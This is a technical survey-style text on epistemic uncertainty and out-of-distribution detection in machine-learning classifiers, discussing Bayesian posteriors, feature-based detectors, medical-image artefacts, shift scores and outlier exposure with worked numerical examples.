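Researchers usually test epistemic uncertainty by checking whether it is higher for pictures from another dataset. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) compared three measures of it, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data. Mutual information separated familiar from unfamiliar pictures most reliably. A measure that counts only disagreement about the top answer was weaker, because it is zero whenever the models give the same top answer, even if one gives it 99% and another 51%. The paper also notes that the ranking can depend on the kind of shift.

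*probly* (2026) ran a similar test with a larger network trained on ImageNet. Deep ensembles and CreRL, which represents uncertainty with a set of probability distributions, both clearly outperformed a single network. Evidential models, which train one network to estimate its own uncertainty directly, were among the worst. On selective classification, the single network was not clearly worse than the other methods.

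But if the fourth view is right, this is a poor test, because the cow photographed with a new camera comes from a different source and should cause no disagreement. *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (2026) makes the same objection. Whether an input came from the training source is a question about P(X), while epistemic uncertainty concerns the label, and one does not determine the other.

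There is some evidence that ranking uncertainty methods by how well they detect unfamiliar inputs gives a different order from ranking them by regret, the part of a model's expected loss that a perfect predictor would avoid. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) compared the two rankings on a version of CIFAR-10 with labels from many people. Their agreement was at most 0.18, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because two runs of the regret ranking agreed at 0.93. On six other image collections, the agreement between the two rankings ranged from −0.30 to 0.26, but those figures are less informative because repeated runs agreed with each other only at 0.48 to 0.74.

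### More data, worse detection

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li and colleagues raise a deeper objection. As the training set grows, the posterior contracts, putting nearly all its weight on a few very similar rules. With unlimited data, the model would have no epistemic uncertainty about its rule, even though inputs from other sources would still exist.

They demonstrated this with a classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks. They used fixed features from a network already trained on ImageNet and trained only a final linear layer. They estimated the posterior with a Laplace approximation, which fits a bell curve around the best weights. As they added training examples, the posterior contracted and the classifier got worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs, approaching the performance of a model with a single fixed set of weights.

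Suppose a classifier separates dogs from trucks with a cut-off on one feature, and the cut-off must lie between the highest dog and the lowest truck. With ten examples the gap is wide, and a cat may fall inside it, so that some possible cut-offs put it with the dogs and others with the trucks. With ten thousand examples the gap is tiny, so the cat is almost certainly on the same side of every remaining cut-off, and the model labels it a dog with high confidence.

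The data settled only which cut-off to use. None of the rules allowed the answer "neither", and more dogs and trucks could never show that the cat belonged to neither group. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) distinguishes between parts of epistemic uncertainty. Uncertainty from a limited sample or imperfect training disappears with enough data and ideal training. Uncertainty from a set of rules that leaves out the true one remains until somebody changes the set. Uncertainty about whether the model still applies in a new domain is a separate part. In this case, the Laplace approximation measured only the uncertainty from a limited sample or imperfect training.

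The experiment therefore refutes the claim that an accurate posterior is enough for a Bayesian classifier to detect new categories, but not the idea that undecided answers deserve less confidence. If the classifier considered a wider set of rules, it would remain uncertain. "Anything with wings is an airplane" and "anything with metal wings is an airplane, and other winged things are none of these" both fit any number of pictures of airplanes, dogs and trucks, but they give different answers for every bird. The training pictures contain no example of "none of these", so the prior alone determines the weight on the second rule relative to the first.

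### Pixels that never varied

A posterior can also fail by contracting too little. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) studied Bayesian networks with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method that approximates the posterior closely. On ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, a Bayesian network was over 5 percentage points more accurate than a conventionally trained one. On heavily pixelated pictures, it was right 44% of the time, compared with 69% for the conventional network. On handwritten digits with added fog or changed brightness, one kind of Bayesian network did no better than guessing, while a deep ensemble stayed above 90% accuracy.

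Some pixels near the border of the digit pictures are black in every training example. A black pixel has the value 0, so the weight that multiplies it has no effect on the training predictions, and the data provide no information about it. Izmailov and colleagues prove that the weight's posterior is the same as its prior. They extend the result to any direction in which the training inputs never vary, such as a fixed sum of several pixels. When noise makes the border pixels non-zero, the network multiplies them by weights drawn at random from the prior.

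Suppose a model answers "7" if its score, 2 + w·x, is above zero. Here x is the value of a border pixel that was always 0 in training, and the weight w is sampled from the normal distribution N(0,1). With x = 0, every sampled model answers "7". With x = 3, the score has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 3, so about 25% of the sampled models give a different answer.

In this linear case the average score is still 2, so only confidence falls. Networks, however, contain units that replace negative values with zero, which keep the noise from canceling out. Although w·x averages 0, max(0, w·x) averages about 1.2, so the border pixel can also change the averaged answer.

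Conventional training avoids this because it includes a penalty that pushes unused weights towards zero, so the trained network ignores the border. Deep ensembles average such networks and ignore it too. They are robust here because they don't represent the uncertainty at all, since the same assumption about the border is built into every member.

Under the fourth view, the Bayesian network was right to become less confident. Many of its rules depended on the border pixels, and the training data couldn't exclude them. The mistake was giving those rules so much probability, since people know that the border has nothing to do with which digit a picture shows. Izmailov and colleagues suggest a prior that keeps weights small along directions in which the training inputs hardly vary. This prior made Bayesian networks about as robust as deep ensembles in most of their tests, though not when the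 contrast of the pictures changed.

This prior amounts to assuming that whatever didn't vary in training doesn't matter. That is sensible for the border of a digit image, but a model with this prior would also learn to ignore a machine's warning lamp if the lamp was off in every training picture.

### Which rules the model may consider

Both failures come from the set of rules and the weights on them. The linear classifier had too few rules to represent the right uncertainty, and the Bayesian network gave too much weight to rules that no person would consider. The table applies four sets of rules to the cow and camel example, with a horse on grass as a new category, on the assumption that a rule limited to the two animals classifies the horse as a cow.

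| Rules allowed | Cow on sand | Cow on grass, new camera | Horse on grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | Sure ("camel") | Sure ("cow") | Sure ("cow") |
| Animal and background | Unsure | Sure ("cow") | Sure ("cow") |
| The same two, and an animal rule that can answer "neither" | Unsure | Sure ("cow") | Unsure |
| Every rule that fits the training data | Unsure | Unsure | Unsure |

The last row is the view that any departure counts. If every rule is allowed, one of them gives "cow" for the old camera and "camel" for the new one, and the training data can't exclude it. Li, Littman and Walsh describe an algorithm for this situation that memorises the labels it has been given and outputs "I don't know" for every other input. They compare it with a more restricted learner using the example of a bar with ten regular customers. One customer starts a fight whenever he is there, unless another,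 the peacemaker, is there too. The memorising algorithm may need a label for each of the 1,024 possible groups of customers. The restricted learner is given the form of the rule, so it has only 90 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker to consider.

Which answers the training data leave undecided depends on the set of permitted rules, and somebody has to choose that set. Taylor and colleagues make this point about the tanks. A Bayesian classifier with a variable for how much the light matters would become uncertain about an American tank in sunshine, but "the trick is having the right variables", which they consider difficult in practice.

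The choice doesn't have to be perfect. MIRI describes a condition called a grain of truth. If P is the ideal prior over rules and Q is the one the system has, then for every rule f

Q(f) ≥ P(f)/k

With k = 100, a rule that should have a prior weight of 20% must get at least 0.2%. Even a weight that small is enough for the right rule to outweigh the others eventually, provided that the system sees inputs on which their predictions differ and learns the labels. The talk reports only preliminary results, for settings where the system keeps receiving labels as it works.

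Nobody writes down a neural network's set of possible rules, which depends on the architecture, the starting weights and the training procedure. Developers can't inspect this set directly. They can test whether the model becomes less confident about a cow on sand or a mole marked with ink, but only after someone has realized that the model might rely on the background or the ink.

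## Can a trained model's own features separate relevant from irrelevant changes?

Most detectors use the features or outputs of the classifier they monitor instead of its input. The hope is that training has kept the differences between pictures that matter to the task and dropped the rest. If so, harmless changes never reach the detector, and nobody needs to list them.

There is good reason to hope that a classifier's features separate relevant from irrelevant changes. Training rewards a skin classifier for telling diseases apart, and representing the border of a mole helps with that, while representing the wall behind the patient does not. Developers also make networks less sensitive to some irrelevant changes. A convolutional network applies the same small filters everywhere in a picture, so it responds to an object in much the same way wherever the object is. Many networks are also trained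 on randomly altered copies of each picture, which makes them less sensitive to those alterations. Even Li and colleagues, who think these detectors are fundamentally misconceived, agree that a detector needs a coarse description of its input. The classifier's features already are one.

Neural collapse could make a classifier's features insensitive to irrelevant changes. In a well-trained classifier, the features of the training examples in each class cluster around the class average, and the averages spread out evenly. If the collapse were complete and extended to new pictures, two photographs of the same disease under different lighting would have identical features, and no detector based on those features could respond to the lighting.

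The degree of collapse does help predict which detectors work, as Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025). They measured collapse in eight ways on the training data and fitted a predictor to networks of one design. For networks of another design, the predictor produced a shortlist of detectors without using any OOD data. The average shortfall from the best available detector was 55–80% smaller with the shortlist than with the strongest single detector used everywhere. This comparison favours the shortlist because it counts only the best detector on it, and a developer would still have to choose one. They also note that collapse often occurs on training pictures but not on test pictures. Their results are good evidence that the arrangement of the features affects how well detectors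 work, although a detector can't recover a difference that the features don't contain.

### Dogs with the features of cats

Li and colleagues trained a network on the airplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10. It correctly classified about 95% of test pictures from those categories. They then showed it dogs and used the Mahalanobis distance from the training features to try to tell the dogs from the trained categories. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats'.

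A detector that uses the outputs has the same problem, since the network computes its outputs from these features. Another small network, trained only on cars and trucks, was as confident that dogs were trucks as it was about real trucks.

These examples show a flaw in the argument that a trained model's features can separate relevant from irrelevant changes. Training keeps the features that distinguish the known categories from one another, but a detector needs features that distinguish them from everything else. For example, a classifier of cats and trucks doesn't need the differences between cats and dogs, but a detector needs them to recognize that a dog belongs to neither category.

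Classifiers with more categories need finer features, so the problem should be smaller for them. Li and colleagues therefore studied four networks trained on the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, with three sources of unfamiliar pictures: ImageNet-OOD, iNaturalist (plants and animals), and a collection of textures. For each network and source, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns to separate the features of familiar pictures from those of unfamiliar ones. A real detector can't be trained this way, because nobody has the unfamiliar pictures in advance. If the oracle's AUROC is 0.90, they attribute the remaining 0.10 to indistinguishable features.

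Even the oracle could not clearly separate the harder sets. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible for any method that uses these features. That claim is slightly too strong, because a linear oracle can miss a difference that a curved boundary would find. They also looked at the layer just before the output, and earlier layers may contain information that this layer has dropped.

### Too many features

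In some networks, the features did contain the difference, but most of the error arose because the distance also included many features unrelated to it.

Suppose unfamiliar pictures differ from familiar ones by three standard deviations in one feature. If the Mahalanobis distance uses only that feature, its AUROC is about 0.97. If it also uses 100 independent features that have the same distribution in both groups, the AUROC falls to about 0.67. The average squared distance is then 101 for familiar pictures and 110 for unfamiliar ones, but the groups overlap heavily because each has a standard deviation of about 15, mostly from the added features.

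To measure this effect, Li and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of features varies most. They applied it to familiar and unfamiliar pictures together and kept whichever number of directions, between 32 and 256, gave the best detection. This raised the Mahalanobis distance's AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For two of the networks, both transformers, it closed nearly the whole gap to the oracle.

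A developer can't make this choice without knowing what the unfamiliar pictures look like. In one of the transformers, the 32 directions that best detected ImageNet-OOD made detection of textures and of iNaturalist pictures much worse. So training could not have isolated a single set of relevant features, because which features were relevant depended on the unfamiliar pictures the model received.

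Two methods are designed to discount irrelevant directions using only the training data. Relative Mahalanobis identifies these directions from the overall spread of the training features, and ViM combines the logits with the part of the features that lies outside the main directions of the training features. With the transformers on ImageNet-OOD, both methods did little or no better than the ordinary Mahalanobis distance, and sometimes did worse.

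### Uncertain about the label, but not about the source

Output-based detectors measure how unsure the network is about which label to choose, not whether the picture is familiar. A photograph of a desk may also show a keyboard and a mouse. All three are ImageNet categories, so the network has good reason to divide its probability among them. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find ImageNet pictures with several valid labels. The networks were much less certain about these than about other familiar pictures, and the AUROC for separating them from ImageNet-OOD was only about 0.6.

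Whether this uncertainty is a mistake depends on what a user needs. If only one label counts as correct, the network should have low confidence in each. If "desk" and "keyboard" are both acceptable, either answer is safe, and sending the picture to a person is unnecessary. Softmax can't give both labels a high probability, because its probabilities must sum to one.

The opposite error also occurred when networks were so confident about pictures of striped patterns that every output-based detector did about as well as guessing. The maximum softmax probability had an average FPR95 of 66.5% across 14 networks and the three unfamiliar collections, so it accepted about two-thirds of the unfamiliar pictures. Adding it to the Mahalanobis distance helped some networks on textures but gave no clear advantage on ImageNet-OOD or iNaturalist.

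For text, Li and colleagues used a language model trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The model classified 96.3% of familiar pairs correctly. When the sentences came from image captions, the detectors did no better than guessing and accepted at least 95% of them. A user who cares about meaning or errors would want the model to accept the captions if it remained accurate, because they have the same three labels as the training data, but Li and colleagues count this result as a failure. The detectors also accepted more than 80% of a second collection, adapted from questions about Wikipedia articles. That result is a better example of a failure because the collection's task is different.

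Adding a "none of these" class to the classifier doesn't supply the missing features either. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "none of these". The network recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar because they resemble cups. It often failed to do so for hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups or skyscrapers.

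### What larger models change

A network trained on a wider range of pictures should be more likely to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat, even if its eventual task doesn't require it. Li and colleagues compared networks up to ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a large transformer trained on internet-scale data. On ImageNet-OOD, the FPR95 of the maximum softmax probability was 77.4% for an ordinary ImageNet network and 56.2% for the large transformer. With the maximum logit as the score, FPR95 improved from 80.4% to 44.8%.

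Larger networks help, but slowly. Even with the largest network, the oracle had more than 5% error, and every practical detector did worse. Using the unfamiliar pictures to choose the best directions would again have closed much of the gap. A bigger network therefore learns more of the relevant differences, but this doesn't reveal which ones the detector should use.

Some of the improvement may also come from familiarity with the test objects. In a comparison of 54 networks, detection improved sharply for some that had trained on the larger ImageNet collection before learning the usual 1,000 categories. That collection contains the ImageNet-OOD pictures, so these networks had already learned features for the objects that were meant to be new. Their scores show that broad training can help when it includes the test objects, but not how well the networks would handle an object absent from all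 their training data.

### Ink that resembles the lesion

Detectors can also miss a visible change that makes the classifier wrong. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, trained a skin classifier on photographs without ink, rulers or colour charts. They tested whether detectors could flag photographs that contained ink or a chart. Red ink was easier to detect than green, purple or black ink, even though it looks most like the reddish-brown lesions.

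The name refers to a psychology experiment in which people counted passes between basketball players in white shirts. Many did not notice a person in a black gorilla suit. Later research found that people notice an unexpected object more often when it resembles what they are watching.

Anthony and colleagues compared 40 detectors on seven benchmarks of skin photographs, chest X-rays and industrial parts. On the skin photographs, detectors that use hidden features had an AUROC 7.1 points lower for marks that don't resemble a lesion than for marks that do. The difference was only 1.5 points for detectors that use the outputs or the last features.

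An experiment with X-rays gives the clearest evidence that the classifier's task causes this effect. One group of networks learned to recognise an enlarged heart from unaltered X-rays, where the heart is bright, and another learned from copies in which the heart was darker. The researchers added small squares of varying brightness to the test images. Bright squares were easier to detect with the first group and dark squares with the second, although the differences were modest, at 6.3% and 4.3%.

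The size of the effect on skin photographs is less certain. In the published results, the gap for detectors that use hidden features averages about 12 points for ink but only 2 points for colour charts. The collection has 22 photographs marked only with red ink, compared with 947 that have a chart in a colour close to a lesion's. Repeating the test with 25 trained networks shows that the result doesn't depend on any one network, but all 25 were tested on the same 22 photographs. The gap for charts is small but more certain, because a gap of about 4 points remained when Anthony and colleagues swapped the colours digitally.

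They also chose the best settings for each kind of mark separately, which a developer can't do without knowing which marks will appear. The choice of layer matters a lot. On one of the layers, the Mahalanobis distance detected red ink no better than purple or black.

### Why variable features hide a change

The Mahalanobis distance gives little weight to directions in which the training data vary a lot, and skin photographs vary greatly in colour. A mark in an unusual colour can therefore change the features a lot and still produce a smaller distance than a slight change in a direction where the training data hardly vary.

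Anthony and colleagues tested this by measuring how well each direction separated marks that resembled lesions from marks that didn't. Directions with more variation in training tended to separate them better, with a rank correlation of 0.47. They then removed (projected out) the five directions most sensitive to this difference and computed the detector scores from the remaining features. The gap between red ink and other ink shrank notably. The gap alone is a poor measure of success, because it could shrink through better detection of black and purple ink or through worse detection of red ink.

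The researchers found the five directions with colour charts and then used them on ink. This suggests that knowledge about one irrelevant factor can carry over from one kind of object to another. But somebody had to choose colour as the factor to remove and label the charts by colour. Training networks on pictures with randomly changed colours, a common way to make them ignore colour, helped some detectors and hurt others. The stronger version reduced the classifier's accuracy by 5.5 points.

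Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier did nearly the opposite. They kept only the directions with the most variation, and this also broadly improved detectors on convolutional networks. The two results probably concern different kinds of variation. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used features from just before the output, where much of the variation comes from differences between categories. Anthony and colleagues found the correlation in an early layer, where colour has more influence. How much the training data varies along a direction doesn't by itself show whether that direction matters.

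The ink results don't fit the hope that a trained model's features separate relevant from irrelevant changes, even if one regards ink as irrelevant. Purple ink reduced the classifier's accuracy by 20 percentage points and black ink by 9, so a detector meant to catch errors should flag both. Detection of a colour correlated only weakly (0.39) with the harm it caused. The ink changed the diagnoses, so the features hadn't filtered it out, but the detectors often missed it.

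### Features that should have been dropped

A classifier may also rely on an irrelevant feature, such as the background, because that feature predicted the label during training. Ming, Yin and Li (2022), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, varied the strength of such correlations and found that detection of out-of-distribution inputs became much worse as the correlation grew stronger. If nearly every waterbird in the training set was on water, a network may label an empty lake "waterbird" with high confidence because it learned to treat water as evidence for that label.

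Marks on medical images can have the same effect. Earlier work cited by Anthony and colleagues found that images with real marks can lead to predictions as confident as those for ordinary images. A mark associated with one disease may therefore raise confidence and make the image harder to flag. This could have happened with the surgical ink that made a commercial classifier label harmless moles as malignant.

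Zhang and Ranganath (2023), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations Improves Semantic Out-of-Distribution Detection*, point out that new objects usually appear in the same settings as known ones. For example, a clinic photographs an unknown disease in the same room and with the same camera as a familiar one. They suggest that out-of-distribution detectors do badly on such pictures partly because the classifier relied on the setting.

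Their remedy is to train the classifier as if the setting and the label were unrelated, and to make its features independent of the setting. For example, if 95 of 100 waterbirds are on water and 5 are on land, counting each of the 5 pictures 19 times gives the two backgrounds equal weight. Detectors based on either the outputs or the features then improved substantially. Training can therefore make a network's features better at separating relevant from irrelevant changes, but here too the developer had to specify which factor was irrelevant.

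### Measuring only the shift that the model responds to

Another approach leaves the classifier unchanged and measures how much of a shift affects it. *TASTE* (Kozyra and Reinert, 2026) combines the distribution of the training data with the model's sensitivity to its inputs, two things that most detectors use separately.

Let f(x) be a number that the model computes from input x, such as the probability of its chosen label, and let p(x) be the density of the training data. Their method applies a Stein operator, a formula whose average over the training distribution is zero:

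L f(x) = Δf(x) + ∇log p(x) · ∇f(x)

The gradient ∇f(x) measures how quickly the output changes as each input changes, and ∇log p(x) points towards where training data are more common. The dot product multiplies the two gradients component by component and adds the results. The Laplacian Δf(x) is the sum of the second derivatives, which measures how the output curves.

A one-dimensional example shows why the average is zero. Suppose the training data follow N(0,1) and f(x) = x². Then Δf = 2, ∇log p = −x and ∇f = 2x, so L f(x) = 2 − 2x². The average of x² is 1 in training, so the average of L f is 0. If the data later spread out until the average of x² is 4, the average of L f becomes −6. An average away from zero is therefore evidence of a shift.

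Other methods based on Stein operators try many functions f to find any difference between two distributions. Kozyra and Reinert use only the deployed model. If q is the density of the new data, they prove that, under mild conditions,

average of L f = −average of ∇f(x) · ∇log(q(x)/p(x))

with both averages taken over the new data. The last gradient describes how the distribution has shifted at each point. Its product with ∇f keeps only the part of the shift that lies along the directions in which the model's output changes, which is what mathematicians call a projection. A large shift at right angles to those directions contributes nothing.

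Their simplest experiment has two inputs, each following N(0,1) in training, and the correct answer is x₂ − x₁. The new data have the same spread, but their centre is 10 units away. For a model that has learned the rule exactly, ∇f = (−1, 1), and the average of L f is the new centre's first coordinate minus its second.

| Direction of the shift | New centre | Average of L f | Change in the average correct answer |
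|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (7.07, 7.07) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | (10, 0) | 10 | −10 |
| (1, −1) | (7.07, −7.07) | 14.1 | −14.1 |

A density detector rates all three shifts as equally unusual, because each moves the centre the same distance. The small network that Kozyra and Reinert trained made its largest errors where the average of L f was furthest from zero, so their score, unlike the density, tracked the errors.

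They found the same pattern with handwritten digits. Moving a digit within a larger black frame changed neither the network's accuracy nor the average score. Rotating it reduced accuracy, and the score rose with the angle. Because p(x) has no known formula for real data, they estimated ∇log p(x) with a separate model and subtracted the average score on training data to correct for some of that model's error. They acknowledge that this doesn't remove errors that depend on the shift, and that there is no simple test of whether the estimate is good enough.

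### A response is not an error

The two-input example also shows the method's limits. A model that computes x₂ − x₁ exactly is right after every shift in the table, but its score is 14.1 after the shift along (1, −1). Here L f(x) equals −f(x), so the score only shows that the model's answers have changed, as they should have. The trained network made errors after that shift because the correct answers were about ten standard deviations outside the range it had learned.

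It is more dangerous for the score to be zero when the change matters. Suppose x₁ and x₂ measure the temperature at the two ends of a metal bar, and the model predicts the flow of heat from the difference. If both ends warm by the same amount, the difference doesn't change, so the score stays at zero. But if the bar gets hot enough to melt, the prediction will be badly wrong. The score is still zero because the model wrongly ignores the bar's overall temperature.

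The dogs that resembled cats are probably another such case. If a network never learned the difference between cats and dogs, its outputs hardly change with that difference, so a method that looks only along directions that change the output would tend to miss the dogs too. But the method should work well when surgical ink changes a classifier's output.

TASTE's results on standard benchmarks were mixed. On CIFAR-10, it had the highest average AUROC of ten methods, at 0.630, compared with 0.608 for the next best. Its advantage came largely from adversarial images, which are designed to change the model's output. On images from other datasets, its AUROC was 0.765, compared with 0.852 for a standard score based on the logits. On ImageNet, a version of TASTE that uses the responses of many categories had the highest overall average, at 0.799, but ViM was better at detecting images from other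 datasets, with an AUROC of 0.943 compared with 0.849.

These benchmarks don't test whether TASTE responds only to shifts that matter, because they count every altered picture as one to flag, even if the classifier still labels it correctly. When Kozyra and Reinert changed the brightness of CIFAR-10 pictures, TASTE had an AUROC of 0.537, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. That is a poor score for detecting brightness changes, but it could be a good result if the classifier still labeled most of the altered pictures correctly.

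### A test that could settle the question

The evidence is mixed on whether relevant directions carry over from one shift to another. Directions that were good for finding new objects did poorly on textures, but directions that Anthony and colleagues learned from colour charts also worked for ink. Charts and ink differ from ordinary photographs in a similar way, so the second result may apply only to closely related changes.

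A larger experiment could test this. Researchers would collect pictures with many kinds of change and record whether the classifier was right about each one. The changes would need to include some that the classifier responds to correctly and some that it wrongly ignores. Researchers would use half of the kinds to learn which feature directions go with errors, then fix the detector, layer and threshold before testing on the other half. If the detector found errors on the unseen kinds nearly as well as an oracle trained on those kinds, the classifier's features would separate harmful from harmless changes in general.

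If a detector using the model's features did not separate relevant from irrelevant changes, comparing oracles would show why. If an oracle can separate right from wrong answers using an early layer but not the last one, the classifier has discarded information that the detector could have used. If an oracle succeeds only with the features of another network, trained on more varied pictures, the first classifier may never have learned the difference. If oracles succeed on every kind of change but each needs different directions, the features contain the necessary information, but someone still has to specify which part the detector should use.

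## Should confidence fall when a known object merely looks different?

The four views disagree most about known objects in an unfamiliar form, such as a dog in fog, a sketch of a chair or a mole photographed with a new camera. The best-known test of such shifts is Hendrycks and Dietterich's 2019 corruption benchmark. They damaged ordinary test pictures in 15 ways, including noise, blur and simulated weather, at five levels of severity. Each picture keeps its original label because it still shows the same object.

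Researchers have since used these pictures both to test whether a model still labels the foggy dog "dog" and to test whether a detector flags the picture. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) does the second. Its detector learns how the fine detail of clean pictures depends on their coarse shapes, and flags pictures whose detail doesn't fit. It separated damaged CIFAR-10 pictures from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.749, which is better than existing methods but far from reliable.

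### Accept the picture or flag it

Li and colleagues think developers should usually aim for the network to answer "dog". Since developers already train networks to ignore changes such as noise, a detector that uses the predicted probabilities can detect the noise only where that training has failed. Making the probabilities more sensitive to noise would help the detector but undo that training.

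Anthony and colleagues reply that some changes of appearance hide or remove the evidence a diagnosis depends on. They describe a continuum from harmless corruptions to changes that make the task impossible, even though the possible diagnoses stay the same. At the far end, they would reject even a correct answer, because the classifier could only have reached it by luck. They also give a practical reason to examine the image itself. A hospital's records can show that a picture came from a new device, but they don't include whether there was ink on the skin.

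The case for accepting a changed image is convincing when the image still contains the evidence needed to identify the object. When the change removes some of that evidence, even an ideal classifier would become less confident. Suppose melanomas and benign moles are equally common. If the details in a sharp photograph are 1,000 times as likely to come from a melanoma as from a benign mole, the right probability of melanoma is 99.9%. If blur leaves only a brown patch that is 3 times as likely to come from a melanoma, the right probability is 75%. A network that gives both pictures the same probability must be wrong about at least one of them.

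Flagging pictures that the classifier handles well can also be useful. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) points out that finding scans with a new view, image quality or patient group can help a model generalise later, because developers can train it further on them. This kind of flag needn't lower confidence, since the system can give its diagnosis and also save the scan for the next round of training.

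### Letting confidence fall as fast as accuracy

A graded answer avoids the choice between accepting everything and flagging everything. Confidence should stay the same when a change causes no errors, fall to the level of guessing when no evidence is left, and follow accuracy in between. For every severity s,

average confidence at s = accuracy at s

In this invented example, a clinic has 1,000 photographs at each of three levels of blur. As before, an error has a loss of 10 and a referral a loss of 1, so the system should answer only when it is at least 90% sure.

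| Blur | Accuracy | Loss from answering all 1,000 | Loss from referring all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 96% | 400 | 1,000 |
| Medium | 88% | 1,200 | 1,000 |
| Heavy | 60% | 4,000 | 1,000 |

Accepting every photograph gives a total loss of 5,600, and flagging every one gives 3,000. A system whose confidence matched the accuracy at each level would answer only for the lightly blurred photographs, which gives a total loss of 2,400.

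It could do better still by judging each photograph separately. Suppose 700 of the photographs with medium blur show large lesions, which the classifier gets right 97% of the time, and 300 show small ones, which it gets right 67% of the time. The average is still 88%. If it answers for the large lesions and refers the small ones, the loss on these photographs is 210 + 300 = 510 instead of 1,000, and the total falls to 1,910.

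Calibrating a classifier on familiar pictures doesn't ensure this. A common method divides all the logits by a constant T, the temperature, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on a set of labelled pictures. With two categories whose logits differ by g, the confidence is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−g/T))

Suppose g is 6 for every lightly blurred photograph and 4 for every heavily blurred one, and accuracy is 96% under light blur and 60% under heavy blur. Setting the temperature T to 1.89 gives the right confidence for light blur but 89% for heavy blur. Setting T to 9.9 gives the right confidence for heavy blur but only 65% for light blur. No single temperature works for both, because the logits shrink more slowly than the accuracy falls.

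Confidence should also be lower for wrong answers than for right ones, and image corruption makes this harder to achieve. In *TrustLoRA*, Zhu and Zhang (2025) found that a CIFAR-10 classifier's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones steadily less well as they corrupted the test images more severely. The classifier also became worse at telling known objects from new ones when the images of known objects were corrupted.

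Worse separation doesn't prove that the confidence is wrong, since a badly blurred photograph may contain nothing that shows whether the answer is right. Testing whether a classifier follows the graded rule requires comparing its average confidence with its accuracy at each severity, as well as measuring the separation.

### Objects that disappear from the output

The graded rule assumes that there is an answer whose confidence can fall. Object detectors, networks that draw boxes around objects and give each box a label and a confidence, can fail without producing one. Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026), in *ContextShift*, tested five of them on objects in unusual surroundings. They kept each object's appearance and changed the background, and they measured how well an object o suits a scene s by how often the two occur together:

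compatibility = log(P(o,s) / (P(o) · P(s))) / −log P(o,s)

The score is 0 if the object is as common in that kind of scene as anywhere else, positive if it is more common there, and negative if it is rarer. A pizza scores 0.87 in a pizzeria, about 0 in a pub and −0.18 in a Zen garden.

The object detectors missed 90% to 227% more objects on new natural backgrounds than in the original pictures. They also drew fewer false boxes, so the main problem was missed objects rather than mislabelled ones.

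Lowering the detectors' 25% confidence threshold recovered only some of the lost detections. Zlotnikov and colleagues counted every box that overlapped the object well enough, whatever its confidence. In the least compatible scenes, the share of objects with such a box still fell by 22.5%. Among objects that had a box both before and after the change, average confidence fell by only 3.34%. For example, if a detector originally drew suitable boxes around 900 of 1,000 objects with an average confidence of 80%, about 698 would still have one after the change, with an average confidence of about 77%.

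The small drop in confidence is less striking because it covers only the objects that kept a box. Confidence in the others may have fallen gradually before their boxes disappeared, which a comparison of two backgrounds can't show. Still, a monitor that tracks only the confidence of boxes would miss these objects. A car that hands control to its driver whenever a box has low confidence won't do so for a cow that has no box. Such a system needs some measure of how reliable the detector is for the whole scene.

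Lowering confidence according to how unusual an object's surroundings are would work poorly, because the detectors did best when the scene was moderately compatible with the object and worse at both extremes. Even in the most compatible scenes, the share of objects with a suitable box fell by 9.9%. Pasting objects onto new backgrounds doesn't fully explain this, since unaltered photographs showed a similar pattern. In those photographs, the detectors missed 29% to 66% more objects in the least compatible fifth than in the middle fifth, and 8% to 23% more in the most compatible fifth.

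Zlotnikov and colleagues retrained one detector with about 11,000 extra pictures in which they had altered an object or its background. The retrained versions missed 9% to 21% fewer objects in ordinary pictures, depending on the kind of alteration. This supports making models cope with new surroundings, but the retrained versions also drew 22% to 36% more boxes, which may explain some of the gain.

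### The cost of training on outliers

If training can make a model more robust, it might also make the model better at noticing what it doesn't know. The question is whether the two aims conflict. The strongest evidence that they do comes from outlier exposure, a method that trains a classifier to be unsure about a collection of pictures from outside its categories. It minimises

average of CE(f(x), y) + α × average of CE(f(x′), uniform)

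The first average is over familiar pictures x with labels y, and the second is over outliers x′. CE is cross-entropy, a measure of how far the predicted probabilities are from a target:

CE(p, target) = −Σ target(k) · ln p(k)

The target assigns 100% probability to the correct label for a familiar picture and equal probability to every category for an outlier. With ten categories, a network that assigns an outlier a 91% probability of being a truck and 1% to each of the other nine categories has a loss of 4.15. Assigning 10% to each category reduces the loss to 2.30, the lowest possible. The constant α sets how much the outliers count.

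Li and colleagues trained two copies of a CIFAR-10 network, one in the ordinary way and one with outlier exposure. The second was better at detecting most collections of new objects, though not handwritten digits, which look very different from the outliers used in training. It was also less accurate on ordinary pictures, and over 10% less accurate on known objects whose appearance had changed.

Lower confidence alone would not have caused the drop in accuracy. A network that gives a picture of a dog in fog a 20% chance of being a dog, and a lower chance of being anything else, still classifies it as a dog. The training must therefore have changed which category the network ranked highest for many pictures. The outliers may have shared features with the altered pictures of known objects, so the network learned to give those features less weight.

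The experiment shows that this way of improving detection can harm robustness, but it used only one network design, one set of familiar pictures and one set of outliers, and other ways may not have the same effect. Averly and Chao found, by contrast, that the remaining errors of more robust classifiers were easier to detect. Anthony and colleagues trained a classifier with random colour changes, which helped some detectors and hurt others, but the milder changes hardly affected the classifier's accuracy.

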